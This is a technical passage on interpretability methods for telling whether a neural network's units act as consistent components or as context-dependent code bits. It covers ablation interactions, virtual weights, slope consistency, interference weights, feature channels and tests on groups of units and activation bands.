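Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. The neurons all support the same behaviour, but the separate losses are close to zero and the joint loss is very large, so a sum fitted to single removals would not predict the joint loss. Part of the excess comes from using KL divergence as the readout, since it grows roughly with the square of a small change. Not every group showed this pattern. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37.

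Saturation and redundancy shrink a unit's effect when its partner is present, while an XOR reverses it. All three produce negative interactions, so the experimenter should compare the unit's effect with and without its partner before dismissing a negative interaction as redundancy.

Normalisation makes units interact even when they have nothing in common. Suppose a red unit adds 3 along one direction, a square unit adds 4 along another, and the rest of the state has a length of 4 along a third. If the network divides the total by its length, the red component is 0.47 with both units on. Removing the square unit shortens the total, so the red component rises to 0.60. The residual for these two units is 1.5%, about the same as the lowest median residual in Ma and colleagues' main settings.

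Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a similar effect in attention, where the weights on all positions must add up to 1. If two positions hold the same value and each has a weight of 0.5, removing the score of either one moves its weight to the other, so the output doesn't change.

The distortion from normalisation can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the measured direct effects of attention heads with estimates that treat the final normalisation as linear. The estimates were off by 49% on average in the original model but exact in a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

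Researchers can control for normalisation by recording its factors in the intact run and reusing them in every ablated run. When Gong and colleagues did this in the GPT-2 name circuit, the chance of ranking a backup head above another head rose from 94% to 98%, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so most of that interaction did not come from normalisation. If freezing the factors makes a residual disappear, normalisation caused it, and the units may still be components.

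Weak activation has the opposite effect and makes code bits look additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction between a part and the rest of the network is at most the product of the two changes and the curvature of the later computation, so small changes produce little interaction. When Ma and colleagues halved each removed contribution, the residual fell in eight of the nine settings they tried. In the scrambled layer, the conjunction $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1+B_1-1)$ gives 0 for every subset if both units are active at only 0.5, so the pair passes with a residual of 0. Experimenters should therefore test two units at the highest activations they normally reach together before calling them additive.

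## Does the unit's contribution downstream depend on its context?

An active unit always adds the same vector $v_i$ to the layer's output, scaled by its activation $a_i$, whether it is a component unit or a code-bit unit. Context can only change how later layers use that contribution, through a nonlinearity, a normalisation step, or attention, which controls how much of one word's state reaches another word. Tracing the contribution from unit to unit shows where the context dependence begins, which can't be seen from an effect measured at the output.

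### Activation times a fixed weight

A later unit $t$ computes its score as a weighted sum of the model's running total, to which every layer adds its output. If $u_t$ is the vector of those weights, the part of the score that comes directly from unit $i$ is

$$\text{attribution}_{i\to t}(x) = a_i(x)\,(v_i\cdot u_t)$$

The activation depends on the input, but the dot product doesn't. If the dot product is 0.5, the unit adds 1.0 to the later score when its activation is 2.0, and 0.2 when its activation is 0.4.

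*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced this factorization. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to approximate one feed-forward layer of a model. Features from sparse autoencoders usually have such a layer between them, and the gradient through it changes with the input. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature in one text, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames drive it too. With transcoders, the dot products give the direct connections for all inputs at once.

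Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on a feature in GPT-2 without reading any of the texts that activated it. They guessed from the weights and activations that it fired on semicolons in parenthetical citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess.

Researchers still use the formula, often with top-k transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a Gemma model with 48 active features per layer. Ding and colleagues applied it to image networks with 1,024 active features per layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls the dot product a *virtual weight*.

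A network built from top-k layers needs no transcoder, since its own layers supply both vectors. This is an advantage because a transcoder's local slopes can differ from those of the layer it imitates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares the full table of local slopes in a transcoder with that of the original layer and finds a cosine of only about 0.3. An inconsistent slope in a transcoder might therefore be weak evidence about the model.

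The formula covers only the direct route. The unit's contribution can also pass through other units or through an attention head, which multiplies it by another fixed weight matrix and by an attention score that changes with the text.

### Measuring the slope in each context

The experimenter first lists the later units that the tested unit connects to and any outputs of interest. In each context $c$, they measure the slope $m_{tc}$, which is the change in later unit or output $t$ divided by the change in the tested unit's activation. They can get this slope for very small changes from one backward pass through the network or from two runs in which the tested unit's activation differs slightly.

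The test has to measure the slope of the later unit's activation, not of its score. If normalisation stays fixed and only the direct route counts, the score's slope with respect to the earlier unit's activation is $v_i\cdot u_t$ in every context. Every unit, including the scrambled A1, would therefore pass a test based on scores.

One number summarises how much the slopes vary:

$$\text{context share} = \frac{\sum_{t,c}(m_{tc}-\bar m_t)^2}{\sum_{t,c} m_{tc}^2}$$

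$\bar m_t$ is the average slope for later unit $t$ over all contexts, and the numerator is the variation in slope between contexts. The denominator is the total squared slope because dividing by the total variance would give a perfectly consistent unit a score of 0/0. The result equals 1 minus the unit share from the ablation test, with the share computed on slopes instead of effects.

In the scrambled layer, A1 has a weight of 1 to each of four conjunction units. The aligned A1 feeds the red output directly. These are the slopes with A1 at ½:

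| Active partner | A1–B1 unit (red) | A1–B2 unit (green) | A1–B3 unit (blue) | A1–B4 unit (yellow) | Aligned: red output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In any one context, the scrambled unit drives only one of red, green, blue and yellow, and the partner determines which. The unit's weights, however, suggest that it drives all four equally. The context share is 75% in the scrambled layer and 0% in the aligned layer.

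The table uses an activation of ½ because at 1 the three idle conjunction units have scores of exactly 0, where the ReLU has its corner. Raising A1 slightly would switch them on, while lowering it would leave them off, so the slope at that point depends on the direction of the change.

In a language model, a context is usually a group of texts, and slopes also vary within each group. The experimenter can split the numerator by group, as with the steering effects. If every object also came in three sizes, grouping the scrambled slopes by size would leave all the variation within groups, which would show that size isn't responsible for it.

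Plotting the effects also helps. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature's effects may line up along one direction, form separate regimes that depend on context, or remain diffuse. The scrambled A1 has four clearly separate regimes, one for each partner. Diffuse effects could have the same context share, but the experimenter would have no obvious partner to look for.

### Components that feed conjunctions

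A unit can have a high context share without being a code bit. If the aligned layer also fed conjunction units, A1's slopes on its four conjunction units would be the same as in the scrambled layer, with a context share of 75%. But all four would feed the red logit, so A1's slope on that logit would still be 1 in every context. The experimenter should therefore follow the contribution at least one step past the first conjunctions.

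Sometimes the variation persists to the output even though the unit is a component. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Features for numbers ending in 6 and features for numbers ending in 9 both feed "lookup" features for the pair 6 and 9, which feed features for sums ending in 5. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, this last-digit pathway shut down, while the pathway for the sum's approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95.

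The lookup step is unavoidable. If a unit that only thresholds a weighted sum fires for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also fire for 1+3 or 2+4, because the weighted sums for the first two add up to the same total as those for the last two. For the same reason, a weighted sum can't detect red in the scrambled layer.

An idealised unit for "ends in 6" would look just as inconsistent as the scrambled A1 if the readout had one logit for each possible last digit, even though the unit plainly stands for 6. The sum ends in 5 when the other number ends in 9, in 4 when it ends in 8, and in 3 when it ends in 7. As the other number's last digit runs through all ten values, the sum's last digit takes each value exactly once. The table of last digits is a Latin square, like the colours in the scrambled grid.

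A relative readout can distinguish the two. Replacing the 6 with a 7 raises the last digit of the sum by one, with 9 wrapping to 0, whatever the other number is. In an arbitrary code, the swap would change the last digit by an amount that depends on the other number. However, the experimenter has to think of this readout, which could be difficult for an operation less familiar than addition.

### Strong weights between units that never meet

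A virtual weight has no effect if the two units are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features in a small 18-layer model and checked which of their connections ever had both ends active over about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Some of these connections may matter in texts too rare to appear in the sample, but an experimenter who lists later units by weight alone will probably waste time on connections the model never uses.

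One correction multiplies the weight by how active the first unit is when the second is on:

$$\text{expected attribution} = (v_i\cdot u_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is 1 when unit $t$ is active and 0 otherwise. A weight of 3.0 between units that are never active together gets a value of 0. If the weight is 0.5 and the two units are active together on 10% of inputs, with the first unit's activation at 2.0 on those inputs, the value is 0.1. Ameisen and colleagues also tried a version that emphasizes inputs where the later unit is strongly active. It made one feature's connections much easier to interpret, but it also raised the values of some tiny weights because the units often fired together.

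Both corrections handle suppression badly. If a "red" unit reliably keeps a "green" unit inactive, the two are never active together, so the expected attribution is 0 even though the connection suppresses the green unit every time. The experimenter should keep large negative weights on the list and test them on inputs where the later unit would otherwise be active.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use weights only to find candidate tokens for describing a feature. They take the tokens that the feature's unusually strong connections point to, then run the model and keep only the tokens that activate the feature. They added this check because strong connections don't always hold across contexts.

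### Connections that come from interference

Some connections exist only because the running total has too few dimensions. Three vectors of length 1 in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. If they are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart, each has a dot product of −½ with the other two. Suppose units for red, square and small write along these directions, and later units read along the same ones. Activating the red unit then lowers the later scores for square and small by ½, although connecting them serves no purpose.

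Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this in small networks, for example with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. A second training run can therefore help separate useful weights from interference, at least if the experimenter can match units between the runs. The pattern was less clean in networks they trained for longer, where the interference became more structured.

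Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the model's prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

They scored each weight by how much it changes the model's output and, for a sample of weights, by whether removing it raises the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. The weights with the greatest effect on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and its measured effect on the output is a much better one.

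Weights can also mislead about what drives a unit. One feature in the same model fired on newlines, but its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. Position signals arriving through attention nearly cancelled these. The important weights were negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens, which stopped the feature from firing on those tokens when attention gave it a similar positive input.

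Interference can pass a test of consistency because a direct interference connection adds the same amount to a later score, per unit of activation, in every context. If the later unit is active in all of those contexts, the slope looks exactly like a component's. To find out whether the connection is useful, the experimenter can subtract $a_i(v_i\cdot u_t)$ from that score alone, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network's predictions get worse.

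### Slopes that hold only nearby

A slope describes what happens when everything else stays fixed, including, in a top-k layer, the set of active units. Ding and colleagues state that the factorization gives a later feature's activation only if the top-k rule has selected that feature on that input.

Suppose the next layer keeps only its highest-scoring unit on, and its top two units score 1.0 and 0.9. Of the two, A1 connects only to the second, with a weight of 0.5. Because the second unit is off, A1's slope on both units is 0. But raising A1 by 0.4 lifts the second unit's score to 1.1, so that unit switches on at 1.1 and the first drops from 1.0 to 0, even though the slopes implied no change.

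Such switches are probably common, since Li often found that removing one feature changed the next autoencoder's active set. A simple precaution is to record the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. Here the gap is 0.1 and the weight is 0.5, so the slopes are valid only until A1 rises by 0.2.

Attention causes a similar problem. Researchers often freeze attention patterns to make the connections between features linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the resulting direct effects are exact but leave out a feature's influence on the patterns themselves. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". Their graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that attention went back to it because "Aunt" came just before. A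 unit for "aunt" could therefore be essential here and work in a perfectly regular way, yet show no slope.

Freezing attention during the experiment also makes direct connections too easy to confirm. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct connection is then almost bound to have the predicted effect, since the prediction and the experiment rely on the same fixed weights. Effects further along the chain are a better test. Over 20 prompts, the influence their graphs predicted between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. This is reasonably good, but the graphs were much less accurate when tracing a change through many layers.

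Even with nothing frozen, a slope can give the wrong estimate of a large change's effect if a later unit has a threshold. Suppose a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2A_1-1)$. Its slope at $A_1=1$ is 2, which implies that removing A1 would lower its output by 2. The output actually falls by only 1, because the unit turns off when A1 drops below ½. At $A_1=0.4$ the slope is 0, yet raising A1 to 1 increases the output by 1. Full ablations and full-strength steering in a sample of contexts would reveal both errors.

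### Association, gradients and real interventions

Guo and colleagues measured how far slopes can be trusted. They define the *intervention attribution* of a change as

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $H$ is the model's activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the experimenter makes to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the local slope of the output. They compared this with the usual evidence for features, which is how strongly a feature's activity is associated with the output over ordinary prompts.

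For features chosen by a statistical importance test, the attribution was typically only 2.8–4.6% of the size of the regression coefficient, depending on the model. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, a model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature with the strongest association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results.

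Gradients predicted the effects of small pushes almost perfectly, and the typical ratio of measured to predicted effect was 1.00 in all four models. When the push was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all features. At five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half. Researchers who use such large pushes in steering experiments therefore need to measure the effects directly.

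Gradients were also better for choosing features. In 16 of 28 comparisons, the feature with the largest attribution also had the largest steering effect. The importance test identified the feature with the largest effect in three comparisons, and the regression coefficient did so in one.

Guo and colleagues trace the gap between association and intervention to three causes. The output may respond along a curve, so that a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the local one. A feature may get credit for others that tend to fire with it. The third cause bears directly on context dependence. When an experimenter removes a feature, the size of the change varies between prompts, and so may the model's sensitivity to it. For a feature at one position in the text, with activation $z$ and slope $\Gamma$, the average first-order effect of removing it is

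$$-\mathbb{E}[z\,\Gamma] = -\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]-\mathrm{cov}(z,\Gamma)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a slope of 3 on one prompt, and an activation of 0 and a slope of 1 on another. The average effect of removing it is −3. Estimating that effect from the average activation (1) and the average slope (2) gives only −2. The remaining −1 comes from the covariance between activation and slope.

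If the slope were the same in every context, the covariance would be 0. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the features they ablated, so the slopes of those features must have varied, even among prompts with the same task, answer and length. This is some of the most direct published evidence that a feature's downstream use changes with context, though the features came from autoencoders and the output was a single log-probability.

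However, a covariance of 0 doesn't show that the slope is constant. In the scrambled layer, A1 is active for 4 of the 16 objects. Between 0 and 1, its slope on the red logit is 1 for the 4 objects that activate B1 and 0 for the rest. Only the red circle activates both units, so the average of A1's activation times its slope is 1/16, which equals the product of their averages (1/4 × 1/4). The covariance is therefore 0, even though A1's slope on red depends entirely on B1. This dependence is visible only in the spread of the slopes.

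## When the component belongs to a group of units or to part of a unit's range

Some units give mixed results. Removing one might lower the red logit for some objects and the green logit for others, with a reliable effect within each colour. Perhaps the network spreads each attribute over several units and the experimenter has tested only one. Or the unit may carry a single attribute when strongly active and something less definite when weakly active. Both possibilities can be tested, but testing them gives the experimenter many more ways to find a passing result by luck.

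### Green as a pair of units

In Thorpe's mixed code, two units together represent green. Suppose four units, C1 to C4, represent colour, and each colour turns on two of them: C1 and C2 for red, C2 and C3 for green, C3 and C4 for blue, C4 and C1 for yellow. Four more units represent shape in the same way. Later layers detect green with $\mathrm{ReLU}(C_2+C_3-1)$ and the other colours likewise.

C2 is active for eight objects. Removing it lowers the red logit for the four red ones and the green logit for the four green ones, so the mean cosine is 0.43 and the unit share is 50%. C3 gets the same scores, with green and blue in place of red and green. Removing C2 and C3 together from the four green objects lowers the green logit by 1 every time, which is a perfect score.

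That comparison makes the pair look better than it should, because C2 alone would also score perfectly if the experimenter tested it only on green objects. Steering does distinguish the pair from C2 alone. Raising C2 adds green to a blue object but red to a yellow one. Writing the whole green pattern into the layer, with C2 and C3 at 1 and C1 and C4 at 0, turns any object green without changing its shape. C1 and C4 must be set to 0 because raising only C2 and C3 on a yellow object would leave all four colour units on, and so all four colours.

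A group can also pass the test because it is too large. In the scrambled layer, A1 and B1 are active together only for the red circle, so removing both has a consistent effect simply because there is only one object to test. Consistency is evidence of a reusable component only if the whole group is active in many different contexts.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes a possible mixed code in a real model. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active, but none responded to red alone. One also responded to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder trained on that layer had a feature whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The feature's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with that of the first neuron and 0.85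 with a weighted sum of the output directions of four neurons, including the first two. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents red in superposition.

### Feature channels

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* that small networks learn codes of this kind through ordinary training. They call the set of neurons that computes a feature its channel, and their theory *feature channel coding*.

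They introduce it with a hand-built network whose inputs are true (1) or false (0). To compute x3 AND x6, neurons 4 and 10 each receive both inputs with a weight of 1 and have a bias of −1, so each computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_6-1)$$

Each neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are true, like the conjunction units in the scrambled layer. When neurons 4 and 10 are both active, the next layer can then treat this as x3 AND x6.

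Channels can share neurons. In the same network, the channels for x2 AND x4 and for x7 AND x9 both include neuron 2. If x2 and x7 are true but x4 and x9 are false, neuron 2 fires even though neither AND is true. The other neurons in the two channels stay silent, so the false signal is weaker than a real one. Using more neurons per channel weakens it further.

Now suppose neuron 4 also belongs to a second channel, with neuron 7, for x1 AND x8. The next layer detects x3 AND x6 with $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_4+n_{10}-1)$ and x1 AND x8 with $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_4+n_7-1)$. Removing neuron 4 switches off x3 AND x6 on some inputs and x1 AND x8 on others, so neuron 4 is a code bit. The channel made of neurons 4 and 10 is a component because it always carries x3 AND x6.

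When both features are present, neuron 4 receives four true inputs and outputs 3. Setting it to zero would destroy both features. To switch off the first detector and leave the second on, the experimenter can instead set each of the channel's neurons to the value it would have if x3 and x6 were false, which is 1 for neuron 4 and 0 for neuron 10.

Adler and colleagues then trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to detect whether both inputs were true in at least one of eight pairs. The channel for x3 AND x11 had six neurons. One of these, neuron 4, also belonged to the channels of three other pairs. Inputs x3 and x4 were not one of the eight pairs. When both were true, only two neurons passed on a positive signal, and another neuron with a negative output weight cancelled it.

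This network had enough neurons to give every pair its own, but training still produced overlapping channels. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because there are many more overlapping solutions than non-overlapping ones. If they are right, a shortage of neurons isn't the only reason code bits arise.

The codes are visible in the signs of the weights. Among hidden neurons with a positive output weight, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical columns of weights, and the positive entries marked their channel. To recover the pairs, Adler and colleagues ignored the signs and matched each input with the one whose column of absolute weights correlated most closely with its own. When the network had enough training data, this almost always recovered the whole formula from the weights alone.

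They also tried a one-dimensional vision task. A network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons had to classify strings by whether they contained four ones in a row. For each starting position, they defined a channel as all neurons with a positive output weight and four positive input weights beginning there. On average, a channel had 12.8 neurons and shared 2.4 with another channel. They then ran the network and counted the pattern as present at a position if every neuron in that position's channel was active enough.

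Over 50 trained networks, this gave the exact set of positions for 82.63% of inputs, even though the networks had learned only to answer yes or no. On the yes-or-no question, the channels gave false positives in 6.8% of cases and missed 7.7%, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the full networks, which also use neurons with negative output weights. Interventions would still be needed to test whether the output depends on each channel in the same way in every context.

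### Calibrating the tests on a known code

Researchers can use networks like these to measure how often a test gives the wrong answer. They know which neurons belong to each channel, so they can run the test on complete channels, which should pass, and on single shared neurons and random groups, which should fail. They can also plant a few ordinary component units. If a test passes 90% of the true channels but also 30% of the random groups, a pass in an unfamiliar network is weak evidence.

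The difficulty is adjustable too. Adler and colleagues trained networks to detect whether any of $k$ combinations of four inputs was present. In a network with $j$ hidden neurons and $\ell$ inputs, about half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of their input weights were positive. Each combination needs four positive weights in a neuron's row, so the average number of neurons available to each is roughly

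$$\frac{1}{4k}\cdot\frac{j}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2}=\frac{j\ell}{16k}$$

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 combinations, this is 2. Errors began to accumulate at about that value in all three network sizes tested. An experimenter could start with a few combinations and add more to see whether a test breaks down before the network does.

These networks have a single linear output, so every neuron would qualify as a component for "the answer is yes". To be useful for calibration, they would first need a separate output for each feature, with a nonlinear step before each one.

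Building the code by hand can provide a larger set of known groups. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The AND of any two inputs is then approximately the average activation of the neurons connected to both. This works for all pairs at once as long as few inputs are true at a time. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs with known groups. The average is linear, so here too the calibration needs a nonlinear reader.

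### Intervening on a whole group

In a network with an unknown code, the experimenter has to propose the groups before testing them. One procedure is to

1. use part of the data to propose groups, from units that are active together or from weights with matching signs;
2. choose new contexts, including some in which the whole group is active and some in which it is silent;
3. remove the group, or write its pattern into the layer, after the selection step and with all other units fixed;
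4. repeat this with smaller versions of the group, to see whether it contains units it doesn't need;
5. compare the results with those for random groups of equal size.

The random groups should match the tested group in activity, as in the single-unit tests. If a layer has eight active units, removing any four eliminates half of the layer's contribution, so a large effect is weak evidence that those four encode the component. Smaller versions of the group need the full test too, because its units may compensate for one another.

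*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers one way to find candidates. For each of 50 neurons, the researchers sorted the texts that activated it into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active. A language model could tell two clusters of the same neuron apart 93% of the time. When it saw only what a cluster's four closest other neurons responded to, it could match a text to that cluster 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other neurons thus often indicate which of a neuron's meanings applies, as expected if the neuron belongs to several groups.

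In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested groups of autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the words of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. Dropping features active on more than 1% of words in general text left separate clusters, some for concepts such as China and some for relations such as "capital city".

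They then asked the model a question, removed the group for the concept or relation in it, and amplified the group for another. In one case the question was about China's currency. Swapping China for Nigeria and currency for capital made "Abuja" the most likely answer, with a probability of 70%. The success rates varied a great deal between tasks:

| Groups swapped | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
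|---|---|---|---|
| concept only | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| relation only | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

If the concept and relation swaps succeeded independently, both would work about 89% of the time for country facts, close to the actual 90%. For translation, both would work about 74% of the time, but the two swaps seem to interfere with each other.

The groups also did better than single features. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature for each concept and relation, the three success rates for country facts were 83%, 83% and 75%. This is decent evidence that the model spreads these concepts over several features. However, a group makes a larger change than a single feature, so random groups of equal size would be a fairer comparison.

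Removing a country-fact group had small side effects, leaving the model's accuracy at 100% on other country facts and 93% on translation. Removing a verb group lowered accuracy on all three tasks, to between 63% and 73%. Some verb groups were probably also mislabelled. Steering towards "sink" in the past tense produced "sought" in one case and "slid" in another, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the group may represent words beginning with "s".

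Two features of the design make the results look better than they would in a held-out test. Deng and colleagues chose the groups by hand, partly by looking at what removing them changed. For countries and translations, they also kept only the features that a concept's group had in common across all relations. This sensibly favours consistent groups, but it means the target combinations had already helped to define the groups. The prompts in the steering test did at least have a different form from those used to find the groups.

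In an earlier study, *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for groups of weights. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images when the other three followed a two-part rule, such as one shape being both inside another and in contact with it. They then searched for a small subset of the weights that could judge "inside" while ignoring "contact", and removed it from the full network. If the network handles the two parts separately, removing the subset should hurt performance more on problems that depend on "inside".

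Many of the networks showed this pattern, including a small language model trained on grammatical agreement. In one image network, "contact" seemed to have a compact set of weights and "number" a more diffuse one. But Lepori and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, and for some tasks the results from the trained networks were no clearer than those from the random ones, so the search itself can evidently produce some of the apparent separation.

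### Units that are components only when strongly active

Labels usually come from the texts that activate a unit most. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested how much of a unit's range such labels cover. The researchers kept only the k most active neurons in each layer and treated positive and negative activations as separate units. They gave a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked it which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

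Many transcoder features in late layers closely match a single neuron. In the layer studied most closely, these features typically fired about a third as often as the matching neuron. The neuron's activation predicted very well when the feature fired, so the transcoder seems to have learned to represent the stronger part of the neuron's range. Both findings concern what activates the neurons, though, and later layers might still use strong and weak activations in the same way.

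Whether they do is a question for interventions. Suppose A1 can range from 0 to 3 and later layers use it in two ways. They add $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1-1)$ to the red logit, and they add $\min(A_1, B_j)$ to the colour that A1 and its active partner $B_j$ encode in the scrambled layer. Each partner's activation is 1. Lowering A1 then has these effects:

| Change in A1 | with B1 | with B2 | with B3 | with B4 | Unit share |
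|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 0 | red −1 | green −1 | blue −1 | yellow −1 | 25% |
| from 3 to 0 | red −3 | red −2, green −1 | red −2, blue −1 | red −2, yellow −1 | 88% |
| from 3 to 1 | red −2 | red −2 | red −2 | red −2 | 100% |

A1 is a perfect component for red when its activation is above 1, but a code bit when its activation is below 1. Reducing the activation from 3 to 0 mixes the effects of the two roles because the change crosses both bands. To test one band, the experimenter should therefore keep both the starting value and the substitute inside it.

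It is best to fix the bands before measuring any effects, for example by dividing the unit's non-zero activations into four equal groups by size. Each band needs its own varied set of contexts. A report should give the share of the unit's activations that fall in the band that passes the test, since a unit that means red only in its top 2% of activations is a code bit most of the time.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) defined a band for each neuron and each concept, such as sports news. The band covered 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the neuron's average activation, and they set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell inside the band. Doing this to half the neurons in one late layer of GPT-2 lowered accuracy on the target news topic by 85 percentage points and on the other topics by 6. Zeroing the same neurons on every input lowered accuracy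 by 87 and 16 points, respectively. In a Llama model, accuracy on the other topics still fell by 48 points with bands, compared with 66 when the neurons were zeroed on every input.

The smaller side effects of intervening on one band of a neuron's range are useful for editing a model, but they don't show that later layers use the bands differently. If a neuron's activation is usually near 2 for sports articles and near 5 for business articles, an intervention that acts only between 4 and 6 will rarely change the activation on a sports article. It would have little effect on sports even if later layers used every activation in the same way. The test for a component has to compare effects between contexts whose activations fall in the same band.

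### Passing by chance

Allowing groups of units and bands within a unit's range greatly increases the number of possible tests. A layer of 8,192 units has about 33.6 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in a thousand passes by chance, a full search will find more than 33,000 of them. Dividing each unit's range into ten steps gives 55 possible bands of one or more adjacent steps, or about 450,000 combinations of unit and band. At the same rate, about 450 of these would pass by chance.

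Fitting weights to a group of units makes it even easier to find an apparent component. Hänni and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, a weighted sum of the neurons can approximate the AND of any two inputs, provided that few inputs are true at once. So finding a combination of units that reads out "red square" is no evidence that training created that combination.

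The experimenter should repeat the entire search with shuffled attribute labels and on an untrained copy of the network, and count how many groups and bands pass. The candidates from the real search then need one more test on contexts not used to find them, with the group, band and predicted effect fixed in advance. If 20 candidates reach this stage and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the expected number of false passes is 0.2.
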